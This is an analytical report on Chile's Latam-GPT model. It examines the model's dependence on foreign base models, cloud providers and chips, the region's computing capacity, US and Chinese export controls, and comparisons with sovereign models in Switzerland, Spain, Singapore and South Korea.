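Meta still publishes open weights, though no longer under the Llama name. Its current models belong to a family called Muse, and it does not appear to have released a Llama newer than Llama 4. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* kept the 700-million-user clause and the use policy.

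On 10 August 2026 Meta released a 30-billion-parameter model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence (Hugging Face (2026), in *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*). The licence has no use policy, no limit on users and no rule about the model's name. The programmer Simon Willison called it a step up from "the janky Llama licenses of old" (Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*). Amanda Brock, who heads the industry body OpenUK, agreed that the licence is truly open source, but pointed out that Meta had released only the weights, without the training data or code (Saini (2026), in *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*).

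Two months later Meta released Muse Spark Open, a much stronger model, on stricter terms (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). According to Lambert, companies with revenue above 20 million dollars a month need a separate licence to use it in products, and the same conditions apply to models derived from it. The airlines that Digevo hopes to serve could easily earn that much. If CENIA built the next version of Latam-GPT on Muse Spark Open, such an airline might need Meta's permission to offer it to passengers.

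| Possible base model | Parameters, billions | Main licence limits | Memory for weights at 16 bits, gigabytes | Rough cost of 300 billion more tokens, dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | Name, use policy, 700 million users | 140 | 360,000 |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 | None of these | 60 | 154,000 |
| Muse Spark Open | 816, of which 42 work on each token | Name, use policy, revenue | 1,632 | 216,000 or more |

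Each cost is an estimate that starts from the 360,000 dollars on Florez's slides and adjusts it in proportion to the number of parameters used for each token, assuming that Muse Glimmer uses all of its parameters. The estimate for Muse Spark Open is probably much too low, because the chips would have to store and coordinate all 816 billion parameters. Muse Glimmer is the more realistic choice, but it has fewer than half as many parameters as Llama, so it may store fewer rare facts about the region.

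Nothing obliges Meta to keep releasing open models. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented American open models as a way to challenge Chinese ones and prevent a few companies from controlling powerful AI. But *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 three weeks after Muse Glimmer and would not say whether it would open the weights. CENIA therefore cannot count on Meta to publish a model of the size CENIA wants, on terms it can accept.

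### Amazon's cloud, then Microsoft's

CENIA trained the first version in Amazon's cloud, and Amazon was one of the five presenters at the launch, according to Access Partnership. By October 2026 the model was running on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. That month CENIA and Microsoft signed a two-year memorandum of understanding, TeleSemana reported. It provides for technical help and joint research as well as the 250,000 dollars in credit. The credit lasts only until February 2027, and the memorandum leaves open what happens in its second year.

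Losing Azure would be inconvenient, but CENIA could recover. Keeping one copy of the model running on four chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each would cost roughly 12,000 dollars a month, at the price of about 4 dollars per chip-hour implied by Florez's cost estimate. The credit easily covers that until February. After that, the same service would cost about 140,000 dollars a year, a quarter of the project's first budget, at any cloud company with similar prices.

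Other companies can already run the model. Featherless lists a version that stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the memory the weights need to about 70 gigabytes. Moving to another host mostly means copying files and adjusting software, so it should take days or weeks.

Training is harder to move because it needs many closely connected chips at once. Amazon, Microsoft and several smaller companies rent out these chips, so CENIA could switch if one of them raised its price or closed CENIA's account. Being able to switch offers less protection against the US government, which could give the same order to every American supplier.

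### The supercomputer in Arica

The project's answer to this problem was a supercomputer at the University of Tarapacá in Arica, in northern Chile. Reports differ on its cost and on whether it exists.

| Date | Source | Cost, dollars | Reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Valverde | 5 million | University had contributed money to install it |
| June 2025 | Marca Chile (2025) | not given | Already training the model |
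| February 2026 | Euronews (2026) | close to 5 million | Due in the first half of 2026 |
| 2026 | IntelliNews | 4.5 million | Under installation, due in the first half of 2026 |
| March 2026 | Rivero | 10 million | University had invested in a centre able to train large models |
| December 2026 | Cooperativa's *Congreso Futuro* (2026) | not given | A project to install a centre |

The machine probably wasn't running by early December 2026. Cooperativa, a Chilean radio station, interviewed the Tarapacá researcher David Laroze about "the project to install" a high-performance computing centre in Arica. That wording comes from a short programme description and could refer to a later expansion, but it fits with CENIA's reliance on Azure in October, months after the machine was due. Marca Chile's statement that the model was already training there was almost certainly wrong. The higher cost in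 Rivero's article may include a building and other equipment, though this is a guess.

Owning such a machine makes financial sense only if people use it constantly. For $4.5 million, CENIA could rent enough computing for 12 runs like the one that produced Latam-GPT, and for $10 million it could rent enough for nearly 28. Owning the machine would also mean paying for electricity, repairs and staff. But a university that owns its chips can keep using them if a cloud company closes its account, and its students can learn to run them.

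Other Chilean projects might help. Centro de Modelamiento Matemático's *U. of Chile together with 64 institions join forces to boost AI* describes a state-funded AI supercomputing laboratory whose partners include CENIA and Tarapacá. A separate 10-million-dollar centre in Viña del Mar will reserve some capacity for the state (Olmos, *Centro de supercómputo de IA en Viña del Mar*, 2026). CENIA is also exploring shared computing with the University of La Serena (El Mostrador, *Impulsan colaboración para fortalecer el supercómputo y la inteligencia artificial en Coquimbo*, 2026).

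These plans start with little existing hardware. Chile came first in the 2026 edition of CENIA's regional AI index but has only 2.1 per cent of Latin America's graphics chips, which developers use for training (Nogales (2026), in *Chile lidera por cuarta vez el Índice Latinoamericano de IA*). Almost all of the region's computing is therefore in other Latin American countries, and an agreement to share it might help CENIA sooner than another Chilean centre would.

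Locally owned computers would still depend on American chip designs. The calculations for Latam-GPT's training assumed Nvidia chips. Chile's national computing laboratory is expanding with machines from Lenovo, a Chinese company, but their processors come from AMD, an American one, according to MADBOXPC's *Lenovo fortalece la supercomputación del NLHPC para impulsar la investigación científica* (2026). If the US government banned new sales, installed chips would keep working, but the laboratory would struggle to replace them.

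### Data, money, people and rules

Data is the most regional layer. Partner institutions keep their originals, and CENIA has copies. If a national library withdrew its permission, CENIA could leave that text out of the next version, but removing what version 1.0 had learned from it would require retraining. Euronews says the project collected more than eight terabytes of data, which would fit on a single large hard drive, so a backup outside the American clouds would cost very little. CENIA has not said whether it keeps one.

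The other countries in the alliance depend on CENIA as a supplier, and it could refuse them. A Peruvian university can download the weights, but it cannot rebuild the model because the corpus is unpublished. At the launch, Access Partnership asked who would decide on updates and maintenance. CENIA does not appear to have published rules that give partner countries a vote.

Most of the first budget came from the region. Microsoft's credit makes up nearly a third of the total when added to that budget, but CENIA cannot use the credit to pay engineers.

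Most of the known staff and contributors work in the region, and Rivero credits the project with training hundreds of technologists and data scientists. The group that maintains the released model may be much smaller. In late July the project's Hugging Face page had 14 members, and a single account had published and updated the model. The page does not list the whole staff, but a foreign employer might seriously damage the project by hiring away only a few people. Microsoft, one of the project's suppliers, will also help draw up the technical plan through its AI for Good Lab.

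| Layer | Mainly regional? | What a refusal would do to version 1.0 | What it would do to the next version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Yes | Very little | Leave gaps in what the model learns |
| Model weights | No | Copies would still work, but public bodies might have to stop using them | Force a change of base model |
| Computing | No | Interrupt the service for days or weeks | Delay training, or prevent it if all suppliers refused |
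| Money | Mostly, but less than at first | Stop upkeep, though not downloads | Stop the work |
| People | Yes | Leave faults unrepaired | Cost months or years of experience |
| Rules | Partly | Put a dispute with Meta before a Californian court | Depend on the new base model's licence |

### Changing the base model

In 2025 Soto set a modest aim for the project, "to have some independence" in decisions about how AI affects society, as Marca Chile reported. Defenders of Latam-GPT can argue that nobody is fully independent, and that depending on a supplier you can replace is very different from depending on the only one. The project's move from Amazon to Microsoft supports this argument, which is harder to make for the base model, Llama.

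CENIA cannot transfer what Latam-GPT has learned directly into another model, because the parameters of different models do not correspond. It would have to train the new base model on the corpus and then repeat the fine-tuning. With Muse Glimmer, the main run would take about two weeks on 128 chips, at the same speed that gave 29 days for Llama. The team would also need new trials to find a learning rate and a replay mixture that limit forgetting.

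CENIA could still reuse much of its earlier work, including the corpus, fine-tuning examples, benchmarks and agreements with partners, and its engineers already have experience with a large training run. If the full project cost close to 3 million dollars, the successful run cost only about an eighth of that. Developers who had built on version 1.0 would have to retest their products.

Part of Llama's licence might still apply to CENIA on the new base. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) shows that Llama 3's licence banned the use of its output to improve other companies' language models. Meta dropped that ban in version 3.1, but anyone who uses Llama's output to improve a model and then distributes that model must begin its name with "Llama". CENIA used Llama 3.1 to grade Spanish web pages for training. On a strict reading, a model built on Muse Glimmer and trained on the pages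 selected this way would need "Llama" in its name. CENIA could avoid this by regrading the pages with a different model.

CENIA has plenty of alternatives to Llama for now. Google and Mistral have published open weights, and Lambert counts more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that were better than the best Western ones until Meta and the American company Reflection announced their own in October. The defenders' argument therefore holds for any single supplier of base models. CENIA could replace Meta within months for a few hundred thousand dollars if it kept its team and found the money.

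CENIA could not replace all the foreign developers at that price, because training a comparable model from scratch would cost many times more. If the developers stopped publishing weights, CENIA could continue training the models it had already downloaded, but these soon fall behind newer ones, as Llama's results against the newer Gemma show.

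## Where does Latam-GPT leave Latin America between the United States and China?

Latam-GPT gives Latin America a little more bargaining power, mostly because its builders have learned to test, run and replace models. It adds less bargaining power as a substitute for foreign models, since governments can already download better ones for free. It doesn't relieve the region's shortage of chips or help governments resist pressure over issues unrelated to models. Ten days after the launch, for example, the US government barred three Chilean officials from entering the United States over a Chinese internet cable.

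### Most of the chips are in Brazil

CENIA presented the 2026 edition of its Latin American AI Index (ILIA) on 20 October. Canal-AR's *ILIA 2026* reports that Brazil has 87.7 per cent of the region's graphics chips and 92 per cent of its processing capacity. El Economista's *América Latina quiere desarrollar IA propia* (2026) reports that Mexico has about 2 per cent of the chips. That is roughly Chile's share, though Mexico has more than six times as many people.

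The index also compares the region with five countries elsewhere, and one of the resulting figures has caused confusion. TeleSemana (2026) wrote that Germany is "29 times" bigger, as if it had 29 times Brazil's computing. The figure is actually a ratio per person, and it covers Germany, Spain, Estonia, Portugal and Singapore together. Those five average 244.7 graphics chips per million people, and Latin America has 8.5:

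244.7 / 8.5 = 28.8

Germany alone could be well above or below that. If the figure is a simple average of the five countries, one cluster in a small country can change it a lot. A cluster of 1,000 chips in Estonia, which has about 1.4 million people, would raise the average by more than 140.

The shares and the regional average give a rough idea of how many chips each country has. The index's 20 countries have about 635 million people, so a regional average of 8.5 chips per million would mean about 5,400 chips in total, assuming that average is for the population as a whole.

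| Country | Share of chips, % | Estimated chips | Chips per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 87.7 | 4,700 | 22 |
| Chile | 2.1 | 110 | 6 |
| Mexico | about 2 | 110 | 0.8 |
| The other 17 | about 8 | 440 | 1.6 |

Chile would then have slightly fewer chips than the 128 on Florez's slides. If they were all modern and in one place, they could repeat Latam-GPT's main training run in about a month. They would need about four and a half years to train a model like Llama 3.1 70B from scratch, which Brazil's chips could do in about 40 days. The real times would be longer because many of these chips are probably older, and they are spread over many sites and busy with other work.

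The index covers only the chips its researchers could identify, and probably misses many in commercial data centres. Brazil has just 49 per cent of the region's data-centre capacity, according to *Brasil domina 49% do mercado de data centers na América Latina* (Sestrem, 2026). Some of the difference is real, since many data centres mainly store files and host websites, but some may arise because cloud companies don't disclose what they have installed.

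Brazil already led in the 2025 edition of the ILIA index, whose website gives it more than 90 per cent of regional computing power. The same passage puts Brazil's capacity at 17 times that of the lowest-ranked country. That ratio cannot be for total capacity, because the other 18 countries would share less than a tenth of the total and Brazil would have at least 160 times as much as the lowest. It may be per person.

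Using a finished model takes much less computing than training one. At the presentation, the telecommunications specialist Raúl Katz said the region has enough infrastructure to run the AI it is likely to use around 2030, TeleSemana reported. If he is right, the shortage mainly limits countries that want to train large models.

### Four ways to get a model

A government that wants AI for a benefits helpline can pay for an American service, run a Chinese open-weight model on computers it rents or owns, adapt an open model as CENIA did, or train its own from scratch.

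| Choice | Rough cost, dollars | General knowledge (MMLU-ProX) / regional questions (Trueque), % | Exposure to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| American service | 1,000 a month for 100,000 answers at one cent each | Not tested; probably the strongest | The company can raise prices or retire the model, and Washington can order it to stop |
| Chinese open-weight model (Qwen3.6 27B) | 3,000 a month to run | 77.8 / 46.0 | Beijing can restrict later versions, and Washington can press governments not to use them |
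| Adapted open model (Latam-GPT) | 360,000 for the main training run, then 12,000 a month | 45.8 / 54.2 | The base model's developer sets the licence |
| Own model, similar to Llama 3.1 70B | 19 million for training, then 12,000 a month | 61.5 / 51.6 if it matched Llama Instruct | Washington can block the sale of chips |

The scores come from Araujo's tests. The running costs assume that each chip costs 4 dollars an hour and that Qwen needs only one. The price of one cent per answer is only illustrative, but it shows how much the comparison depends on the number of users. At that price, the 12,000 dollars a month needed to run Latam-GPT would buy 1.2 million answers from an American company. A town hall that gets 100,000 questions a month would pay the company only 1,000 dollars, but it couldn't use the service if privacy required keeping the questions on its own machines.

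Free weights are available from the United States too. Google's Gemma 4 31B had the best results on both tests and should also run on a single chip. A ministry that downloads Gemma avoids paying for training and gets a better model for most purposes, though Latam-GPT did better on the regional facts in CHOCLO. The ministry would still depend on Google for the next version.

Brazil is the country best placed to train its own model. According to Ferreira (2026) in *Soberania Digital*, it plans to build a supercomputer in its northeast for 1 billion reais, as part of a technology park estimated to cost 1.8 billion by 2027. At five reais to the dollar, the computer alone would cost about 200 million dollars, more than 350 times Latam-GPT's first budget. Brazil is also spreading its risk between the two powers. *Brasil crea iniciativa de supercomputadoras con IA* (2026), a Reuters story in La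 República, reports that in August the government divided a set of AI supercomputer projects, mainly for developing large language models, between China and the United States.

Few of its neighbours could do the same. El Español's *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026) reported that about 85 per cent of the countries in the index have a national AI strategy, but only Brazil and Colombia have a budget to carry it out. At the index's presentation, Juan Moscoso, a sales manager at the chip company AMD, proposed a regional system for sharing computers across borders, according to El Economista. AMD would benefit from more demand for chips, but the idea makes sense for countries that need a large cluster for only a few weeks a year. In practice they would mostly borrow from Brazil, and would need an agreement on who uses the machines when Brazil wants them too.

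### Export rules on chips and models

New rules in Washington and Beijing affect these choices. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting abroad the Nvidia chips they could not import.

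The rule seems to depend on who uses the chips, not on which model they run, so a Chilean ministry could probably still run Qwen on rented Nvidia chips. But a data centre in São Paulo might need a licence to rent thousands of those chips to a Chinese developer, and its owner might turn the customer away to avoid the trouble.

The rule could also slow the supply of free Chinese models. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to these chips, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

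China proposed its own export controls on 16 October. The draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some models, but exempts anything already public through open-source releases or papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chilean university could therefore keep using a Qwen model it has already downloaded. Future open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Even so, developers who could once decide alone to release a model may in future also need the government's consent.

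The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but it does not restrict foreigners' access to Chinese models through websites, apps or programming interfaces. If Beijing classed a future model as restricted, a Latin American government might be unable to run it at home but still able to send questions to a server in China, which would give the government less sovereignty than running the model itself.

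### The cable to Hong Kong

The Chilean cable dispute shows how the United States can press a government without using export rules. State-owned China Mobile wants to lay a fibre-optic cable from Concón, near Valparaíso, to Hong Kong. All of Chile's internet traffic to Asia currently passes through the United States, and American companies have a de facto monopoly on the country's international fibre connections. Jorge Heine, a former Chilean ambassador to China, made this point in an interview summarised in the Pardee School of Global Studies' *Heine Discusses U.S. Visa Sanctions Over Chile–China Undersea Cable Proposal*.

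Chile granted the company a concession on 27 January 2026 and annulled it two days later, according to *U.S. Revokes Visas for Chilean Officials in Clash Over China-Backed Pacific Cable*, from the news aggregator Particle.news. MercoPress (2026) reported that the US State Department imposed visa restrictions on three Chilean officials on 20 February, including the transport and telecommunications minister, Juan Carlos Muñoz. It also barred their immediate families, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the three of undermining regional security, according to Mufarech and Gonzalez in *US Revokes Visas For Chile Officials Over China Cable Plan*.

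The US ambassador, Brandon Judd, said he had warned Chile about cyberattacks on its telecommunications and received no reply. Boric condemned the bans. Heine objected that Washington had punished officials for considering a policy rather than adopting one (Pardee School of Global Studies, *Heine on U.S. Pressure and Chile’s Digital Ambitions*, 2026).

The decision passed to José Antonio Kast, who succeeded Boric on 11 March. By June his government had still not decided, while construction of another Pacific cable, Humboldt, was moving ahead, according to T13's *Cómo avanza el cable submarino de Google con el Estado* (2026). Google is building Humboldt with a Chilean state company. In September, Kast's minister Louis de Grange contradicted Judd's claim that the Chinese project was finished, saying the process was following "its natural course" (interview in CNN Chile's *Biministro De Grange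 confirma vigencia de proyecto de cable submarino chino*).

Three Chilean state bodies were reviewing the cable by then, and the telecommunications regulator had raised more than seven points about cybersecurity and data protection, according to T13's *Cable chino* (2026). Vicuña's *China Mobile reafirma planes de inversión en Chile* (2026) reported that in mid-November the regulator was still studying the cable and China Mobile still wanted to build it. Kast was about to visit China, but the cable was not a priority for the trip, according to BioBioChile's *El cable submarino chino queda fuera de las prioridades de la gira* (2026).

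The visa bans probably contributed to the delay, but it is hard to say how much. Chile had annulled the concession three weeks before the bans, though US officials may already have been pressuring it in private. The security questions may also be genuine, and any new government might have wanted to review such a project.

The bans were easy for Washington to impose because they required no trade embargo or court case and targeted individuals instead of the whole country. An official who bought Chinese servers for an AI centre might reasonably worry about similar treatment, and Latam-GPT would not protect that official. Washington has shown no sign of objecting to Latam-GPT itself and has little reason to, since CENIA built the model on Llama and trained it in Amazon's cloud.

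China also uses pressure in the region. In the same month, it made public threats and retaliated after Panama annulled two Chinese port contracts, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China in Latin America* (2026).

### Is Latam-GPT a useful fallback?

CENIA does not present Latam-GPT as a rival to OpenAI or China's DeepSeek, and Durán told Bove in July that he does not seek to compete with other initiatives. The project therefore does not aim for the strongest bargaining power, which comes from having a replacement ready.

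A replacement gives a buyer bargaining power by lowering the most it should be willing to pay:

highest acceptable price = value of the service − value of the best fallback

Suppose an American service would save a health ministry 10 million dollars a year in staff time, and a free model such as Gemma would save 7 million after running costs. The ministry should pay no more than 3 million a year for the American service. If Latam-GPT would save 5 million, the limit stays at 3 million, because Gemma is the better alternative. Latam-GPT would lower the limit only if the ministry could not use the better free models. The limit would then be 5 million, instead of 10 million without Latam-GPT.

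That situation is possible but unlikely. Latam-GPT needs the same kinds of chips as the other models and is subject to Meta's licence, so a measure that cut off access to Gemma and Qwen would probably affect it too. Latam-GPT could be the best free option for work that depends on regional facts, such as a program that answers tourists' questions. But unmodified Llama is less than two points behind on CHOCLO, so even there Latam-GPT adds little bargaining power.

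### Data and skills

The partners' archives could give Latin America more bargaining power than the model does. Foreign developers might offer money, computing or better terms for court decisions and library collections that their web crawlers have missed. But CENIA has promised to publish the corpus, and once it does, OpenAI and DeepSeek could presumably train on it, leaving the region with only newer material to trade. Keeping the corpus closed would preserve that bargaining power but break a promise to the region's researchers.

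A change in copyright law could create a similar conflict. TeleSemana reported that the index recommends rules better suited to research. A broad exception that let anyone mine the region's texts would help both CENIA and foreign companies. An exception limited to non-commercial research would strengthen the region's bargaining position more, but it might also stop local firms from building products.

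Skills are the more convincing source of bargaining power because they make every fallback more useful. If consultants would charge the health ministry 2 million dollars to switch models, and its own engineers could do it for half a million, its fallback is worth 1.5 million dollars more, whichever model it chooses. Skilled staff can also check a seller's claims before the ministry signs a contract. CENIA has already changed cloud suppliers and written regional tests that others can use to compare models.

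It isn't clear how many people outside CENIA have gained these skills. The index records some progress in the region. Fourteen of its 20 countries now have doctoral programmes in AI, according to TeleSemana. Argentina was losing people with AI skills in 2022, but by 2025 about as many were arriving as leaving, Canal-AR reports. But Katz thinks universities are not training the specialists the industry will need.

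### Fifteen countries, separate deals

Latin American governments would get better terms for these skills and archives if they negotiated together. A foreign developer that wants Spanish-language court records can approach another country if Chile asks too much, but it would have fewer alternatives if all 15 countries in the alliance set common terms. The alliance has shared text and labour, but there is no sign that its members buy AI or license their archives together.

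Latin American countries have recently dealt with the two powers mostly individually. In February, Argentina, Ecuador, Mexico, Paraguay and Peru reached agreements with the United States after a summit on critical minerals, while Uruguay signed more than twelve with China, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Minerals may give some of these countries more leverage than any language model. Chile's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, said in October that the government was studying how to use the country's minerals to enter the semiconductor industry, and admitted that it should have started earlier.

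Governments can also gain access to AI by joining a group led by one of the powers. That month Argentina joined the Kyoto Vision, a White House initiative on AI for science with 17 member countries, including Chile. Its members promised to give researchers wider access to AI tools, data and infrastructure, according to the Inversor Latam column *Soberanía tecnológica en la era de la IA* (2026). If the promised computing arrives, it could be worth more to a laboratory in Santiago than Latam-GPT, but the laboratory would then depend on good relations with Washington.

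## How does Latam-GPT compare with sovereign models outside the region?

Latam-GPT had far less funding than the models that public institutions in Switzerland and Spain trained from scratch. CENIA has also published less about it than teams in Singapore and the Basque Country have about models they adapted in much the same way, so starting from Llama does not explain the poor documentation. The project's organisation is more unusual than its technology, because institutions in 15 countries support it without a common budget or a treaty.

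Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center built ALIA with money from the Spanish government. AI Singapore, a national research programme, developed SEA-LION, and the University of the Basque Country developed Latxa.

| | Latam-GPT 1.0 | Apertus 1.5 70B | ALIA-40b | SEA-LION-v4.8 120B | Latxa 3.1 70B |
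|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Llama 3.1 70B | None (own model since 1.0) | None | Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct |
| Parameters, billions | 70 | 70 | 40 | 120, of which 12 work on each token | 70 |
| Tokens in the team's own pretraining | 297 billion | 15 trillion, then 2 trillion | 9.37 trillion | 33.5 billion | 4.2 billion |
| Budget | 550,000 dollars at first; close to 3 million "mobilized" | Unknown for Apertus alone | 8.4 million euros for related language work; computing separate | Unknown | Unknown |
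| Computers for training | Amazon's cloud | Swiss public supercomputer | Spanish public supercomputer | 32 Nvidia chips for pretraining, owner unknown | Italian public supercomputer |
| Licence | Llama 3.1 | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Unknown | Llama 3.1 |
| Training text | Unpublished | Every dataset listed and available | Sources listed | Mixture described | Basque corpus published |
| Makers' own test results | None found | Published | Unknown | Published | Published |
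| Evidence of use | 891 downloads shown in late July | 4 million downloads of all versions, at least 70 deployments | Government reports use by firms and public bodies | Unknown | Unknown |

### What Switzerland gets from its own model

The larger version of Apertus 1.0, from September 2025, has as many parameters as Llama 3.1 70B and was trained on about as much text. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe a corpus of 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40 per cent of the text in languages other than English. They trained the model on up to 4,096 chips at once. Renting the computing for a run that size would have cost CENIA roughly 19 million dollars.

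The Swiss team controls its model's training data. Many websites have a file called robots.txt that lists the pages crawlers should not visit. Hernández-Cano and colleagues applied the restrictions in force in January 2025 to older crawls as well. If an Argentine newspaper was blocking AI crawlers that month, they also removed its articles from 2019. CENIA can remove a newspaper from its own corpus, but it cannot find out whether Meta trained Llama on the same articles.

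The Swiss team also used a training method called "Goldfish" to make the model less likely to repeat texts word for word. The method leaves some tokens out when calculating the model's error. The model isn't trained to predict those tokens, so it tends to diverge from the original text when reproducing a passage. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that this worked even for passages repeated 128 times during training. CENIA could use the method on its own text, but not on the 15 trillion tokens that Llama had already been trained on.

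Version 1.5 of Apertus followed on 24 July 2026, according to CSCS (2026). It can take in images and audio. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) list every dataset and publish the training code, the model from before fine-tuning, and versions from several later stages. Outsiders can therefore test what each stage added or damaged, which is impossible with Latam-GPT.

The Apertus team made version 1.5 through continued pretraining, as CENIA did with Llama, but started from its own earlier model. Xu and colleagues estimate that this took about 1.1 gigawatt-hours of electricity for both sizes of Apertus, about a fifth of the roughly 5 used to train version 1.0. The upgrade used around 2 million chip-hours, which would cost 8 million dollars at the price of 4 dollars an hour implied for Latam-GPT, or about 22 times the cost of CENIA's main run.

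Switzerland could afford this because it already had the computers. According to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*, the programme behind Apertus started with more than 10 million chip-hours, worth about 40 million dollars at the same price, and the federal universities' governing body added 20 million francs. These sums also pay for research on models in fields other than language.

### Is Apertus any good?

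Apertus is still behind the leading models. Federico Magnolfi, who works on language processing at the Swiss company Artificialy, estimated that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models when it came out (Ibrahim, 2026, *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that openness has a drawback, because a fully open project is unlikely to use some data. Version 1.5 is better at most things but not at recalling facts. Xu and colleagues report that, on one set of short factual questions, the models attempt more than eight in ten and make up an answer to roughly six or seven in ten.

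Even so, organisations use Apertus. Ibrahim reports four million downloads in the first year and at least 70 deployments outside the team. The canton of Ticino has installed an Apertus translation tool on its own computers because many of the documents it translates are confidential, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, tested Apertus in a service that answers residents' questions about the city, but had not used it for any client by September 2026. Liip's main complaint was that the model's answers sometimes went beyond what the sources supported.

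Latam-GPT had 891 downloads by late July, far fewer than Apertus's four million, though it had been out for only two months and download counts are a poor measure of use. But Apertus also comes in an 8-billion-parameter version, which a school or small company can run on a single ordinary graphics card if it compresses the weights. CENIA released Latam-GPT only in a 70-billion-parameter version, so most of the people it wants to reach cannot run it themselves.

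The Swiss team also had help with testing from about 50 engineers and experts at 15 organisations, who tried version 1.5 a month before its release. One company, OnPrem.ai, found a wrong setting that let the model keep generating text after it had finished a request to another program, so it made up the program's reply. Latam-GPT's fault with the repeated word "assistant" seems similar, and outside testers might well have caught it before the release.

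CENIA could also use Apertus as its next base model. AI Singapore has already built one version of SEA-LION on it, and Teo explained that researchers sometimes "need to know exactly what data was used". A Latam-GPT built on Apertus would have a fully documented base and a freer licence than Llama's, though users must accept a use policy before downloading the weights. CENIA would pay nothing for the 15 trillion tokens of earlier training. It could mix some of the original training text into its own (a technique called replay), which it couldn't do with Llama.

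However, Apertus is weak in mathematics, reasoning and factual recall, and Latam-GPT already does badly at the first two. CENIA would also have had to wait until the autumn of 2025 to consider Apertus for version 1.0.

### Spain's model and its missing computing bill

Spain also trained its model from scratch, but gave more weight to its own languages. According to the *ALIA-40b Model Card*, the Barcelona team used 9.37 trillion tokens in 35 European languages and programming code. For the first part of training, it doubled the weight of Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque, and halved that of English and code. Training took more than eight months on the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer, according to Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *ALIA, Europe's first public, open and multilingual AI infrastructure*.

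The same centre had already built Salamandra, a family of smaller models. The Catalan government, the Spanish government and the European Union paid for the data, according to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025).

By the rule used for Latam-GPT, the computing for ALIA-40b comes to:

6 × 40.4 billion × 9.37 trillion = 2.27 × 10²⁴ operations

That is 18 times Latam-GPT's main run and would have cost about 6.5 million dollars at the same price. The published budget for ALIA's language work has no line for computing because the supercomputing centre runs the supercomputer. *Resolución de 27 de marzo de 2026* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2026) records a state contribution of 8.43 million euros. The centre and four universities share 7.66 million of it to work on text collections, voice models, small specialised models and test questions. About 5.4 million of their share pays for staff, and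 the rest pays for subcontractors, travel and publicity.

MareNostrum 5 has its own, much larger budget. Expanding it for AI will cost 129 million euros, according to the Gobierno de España (2026). EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing body, pays half, and Spain, Portugal and Turkey share the rest. A country that has already paid for a supercomputer can train a large model with a modest project budget. CENIA had hoped for a similar arrangement, on a much smaller scale, with the machine in Arica.

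ALIA discloses more about its data than Latam-GPT but less than Apertus. The Barcelona team names its sources but provides a summary of their licences only on request by e-mail. The sources include the Latxa team's published Basque corpus and a collection of Brazilian web pages. If CENIA published its own corpus, the next Spanish model could likewise use its Peruvian library records. That would serve one of the project's goals, improving foreign models' coverage of Latin America, even if nobody chose Latam-GPT itself.

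There is less evidence that people use ALIA. In March 2026 the Gobierno de España (2026) said that companies and public bodies were already using it. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center describes one version more cautiously, as part of an experimental scientific project provided "as-is". Spain also has a problem similar to CENIA's, because the 8.43 million euros came from the EU's pandemic recovery fund, which required the partners to finish the work by 30 June 2026.

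### South Korea's stricter rule

South Korea has made independence from foreign models a condition of public support. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, led by companies such as LG and SK Telecom, to build national models. News reports valued the programme at about 530 billion won, or 390 million dollars. The ministry planned to drop teams at regular reviews, and in January 2026 it dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company. One reason was that Naver's model used weights from Alibaba's Qwen in the component that processes images.

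Latam-GPT, SEA-LION and Latxa would all fail this test because each began with a complete foreign model. The rule may suit a country that makes its own memory chips and has several companies able to train large models. If Chile had adopted it, CENIA could not have built a 70-billion-parameter model with the money it had.

### How SEA-LION changed its base model

AI Singapore avoids depending on one foreign developer by changing base models often. It built version 3.5 of SEA-LION on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma 2, and version 4 on newer Gemma models and Qwen, according to *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on a different Southeast Asian model. Version 4.8, from September 2026, uses Nvidia's Nemotron 3. Including the edition based on Apertus, SEA-LION has used American, Chinese and Swiss base models.

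Each change lets the team benefit from other developers' progress. Latam-GPT, by contrast, is still built on a model from July 2024, and Google has since released a model less than half its size that scores much higher on general tests.

The cost can be small. AI Singapore's technical report, *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), gives the chips and hours used for each stage of training. For the 120-billion-parameter model, continued pretraining took 32 chips for 187 hours, and the later stages began with 112 chips and took 24 hours. That is about 8,700 chip-hours, or $35,000 at $4 per chip-hour, roughly a tenth of what CENIA's main run cost. The saving comes partly from training on only 33.5 billion tokens and partly from the model's design, which uses only 12 billion parameters for each token. The estimate leaves out salaries, data and failed runs.

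The team compared the result with Nvidia's own version of the model in seven languages:

| Language | Nvidia's model | SEA-LION-v4.8 | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 5.0 | 31.4 | 26.4 |
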